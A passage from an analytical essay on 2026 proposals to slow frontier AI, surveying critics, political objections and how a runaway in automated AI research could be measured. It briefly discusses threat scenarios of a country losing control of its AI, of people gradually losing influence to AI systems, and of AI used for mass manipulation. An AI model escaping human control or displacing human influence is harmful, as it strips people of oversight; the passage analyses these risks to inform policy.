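Ahmed also uses an argument by the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks that human intelligence lies mostly in civilisation, with its books, tools and institutions, and that each brain is only one module of this larger system. The system has long been improving itself without an intelligence explosion, so Chollet does not expect better brains to cause one. His argument treats humanity as an existing composite intelligence. It is a good reply to anyone who imagines a single brilliant AI working in isolation, but today's AI agents can read the books and use many of the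 tools. They could also add millions of workers to the system at once, which no new brain has done.

Ahmed's main fear is that corporations and governments will use AI to manipulate people on a large scale, while ecological and economic crises are already making societies less stable. Such manipulation doesn't require superintelligence. Delaying the next model would not stop a government from misusing the current one, so addressing his concern would require rules about who controls AI as well as how fast it develops. But he is wrong to treat manipulation and runaway AI as alternative dangers. Chan and colleagues also worry about concentrated power, and faster AI research could make manipulation more effective.

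Hassani (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Monism*, worries less about a singularity than about the "premature assumption" that one has arrived, which might lead institutions to hand important decisions to systems that are still brittle. AI laboratories could make the same mistake by trusting automated research before it is reliable, so company leaders who announce that the singularity has begun may be adding to the danger.

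Jedlička examines scenarios without an intelligence explosion. In one, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and unemployment accumulate until society collapses. In another, people gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI runs them better. As mentioned in connection with Hugo de Garis, Jedlička criticises these scenarios for leaving out organised opposition.

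Jedlička therefore distinguishes the technological singularity from a *social singularity*, the point at which people react to the expected machines strongly enough to change how AI develops. The social singularity could come first and even prevent the technological one, which would make the forecast "self-defeating". The calls of 2026 may be the beginning of a social singularity, but a six-week delay at one company is too small a change to count as one. Jedlička relies mostly on historical comparisons and admits that nobody can say when such an upheaval would come.

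His idea implies that if those who want a slowdown succeed, no explosion will happen, and they may look as mistaken as if there had never been any danger.

### The case against a brake

President Trump rejected the slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that he called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He also said, "Whoever wins AI, wins". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "Nothing else would matter" if China took the lead.

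These last two remarks make most sense if something like an intelligence explosion is coming, because an ordinary technology gives the leading country an advantage but rarely decides everything else. Trump and Amodei can both assume that such an explosion is coming and still draw opposite conclusions.

A larger prize does make racing more attractive. In the earlier example of two countries, racing against a rival that held back stopped being worthwhile once the chance of killing everyone passed 50 percent. If winning is worth ten times as much as the present situation, instead of twice as much, that threshold rises to 90 percent. But nobody wins if the country that wins the race can't control its own AI, a possibility that "whoever wins AI, wins" leaves out.

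China's objection was different. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, which saw an attempt "to curb China’s Al development through technological barriers". Amodei gave the newspaper some grounds for this view, because he wants China to join in restraint but also wants to restrict its supply of advanced chips so that the United States keeps its lead. China has less reason to accept limits if it expects to stay behind.

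Peter Thiel fears that a global effort to restrain AI would end in tyranny, and the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam has a similar but less theological worry. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam complained that Amodei writes pages about making AI trustworthy and nothing about the officials who could switch it off. Mynavi News notes that Amodei does want authorities to follow clear procedures when they block a model, but procedures protect people only if courts and voters can enforce them.

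Le Pogam also suspects that the leading companies want rules that only they can afford. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, so it has a strong interest in seeming responsible and in keeping competitors out. Compulsory audits could burden smaller companies. But the waiting period applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it would help competitors with weaker models catch up.

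### The measurement that would settle it

Amodei offers the American and Soviet agreements on nuclear missiles as a model for a speed limit on AI. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering everyday questions. Any useful measurement will have to come from inside the companies.

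According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Chan and colleagues want companies to report the share of research they have automated, the rate of progress, how they divide their research spending, and where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. The share of automated research gets the most attention, but it can't establish whether progress is accelerating, because it could reach 100 percent while progress stayed steady if discoveries became harder quickly enough.

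The runaway argument depends on whether progress keeps getting faster when the number of chips and human researchers stays the same. Suppose evaluators record how long a company takes to halve the computing power needed for a fixed set of difficult tasks. They correct for new chips and staff, and keep the tasks secret so no model can train on them. The table shows three hypothetical results.

| Months needed for each successive halving | What is happening |
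|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | Steady exponential progress |
| 8, 4, 4, 4 | A single speed-up, after which progress is steady again |
| 8, 6, 4.5, 3.4 | A runaway, for as long as the pattern lasts |

The single speed-up would be easy to mistake for an explosion, and it would also meet a test of sustained twofold acceleration. If Anthropic reports such an acceleration in a future system card, it will still need several more measurements to show a runaway. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* considers a similar outcome, in which automated research speeds up progress of a familiar kind and matters less than the industry believes.

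In the runaway scenario, each halving takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the whole series would take 32 months. Evaluators would need at least three halvings to see the pattern, and the first three would take 18.5 months. The next would take less than three and a half months, which is very little time to negotiate a treaty.
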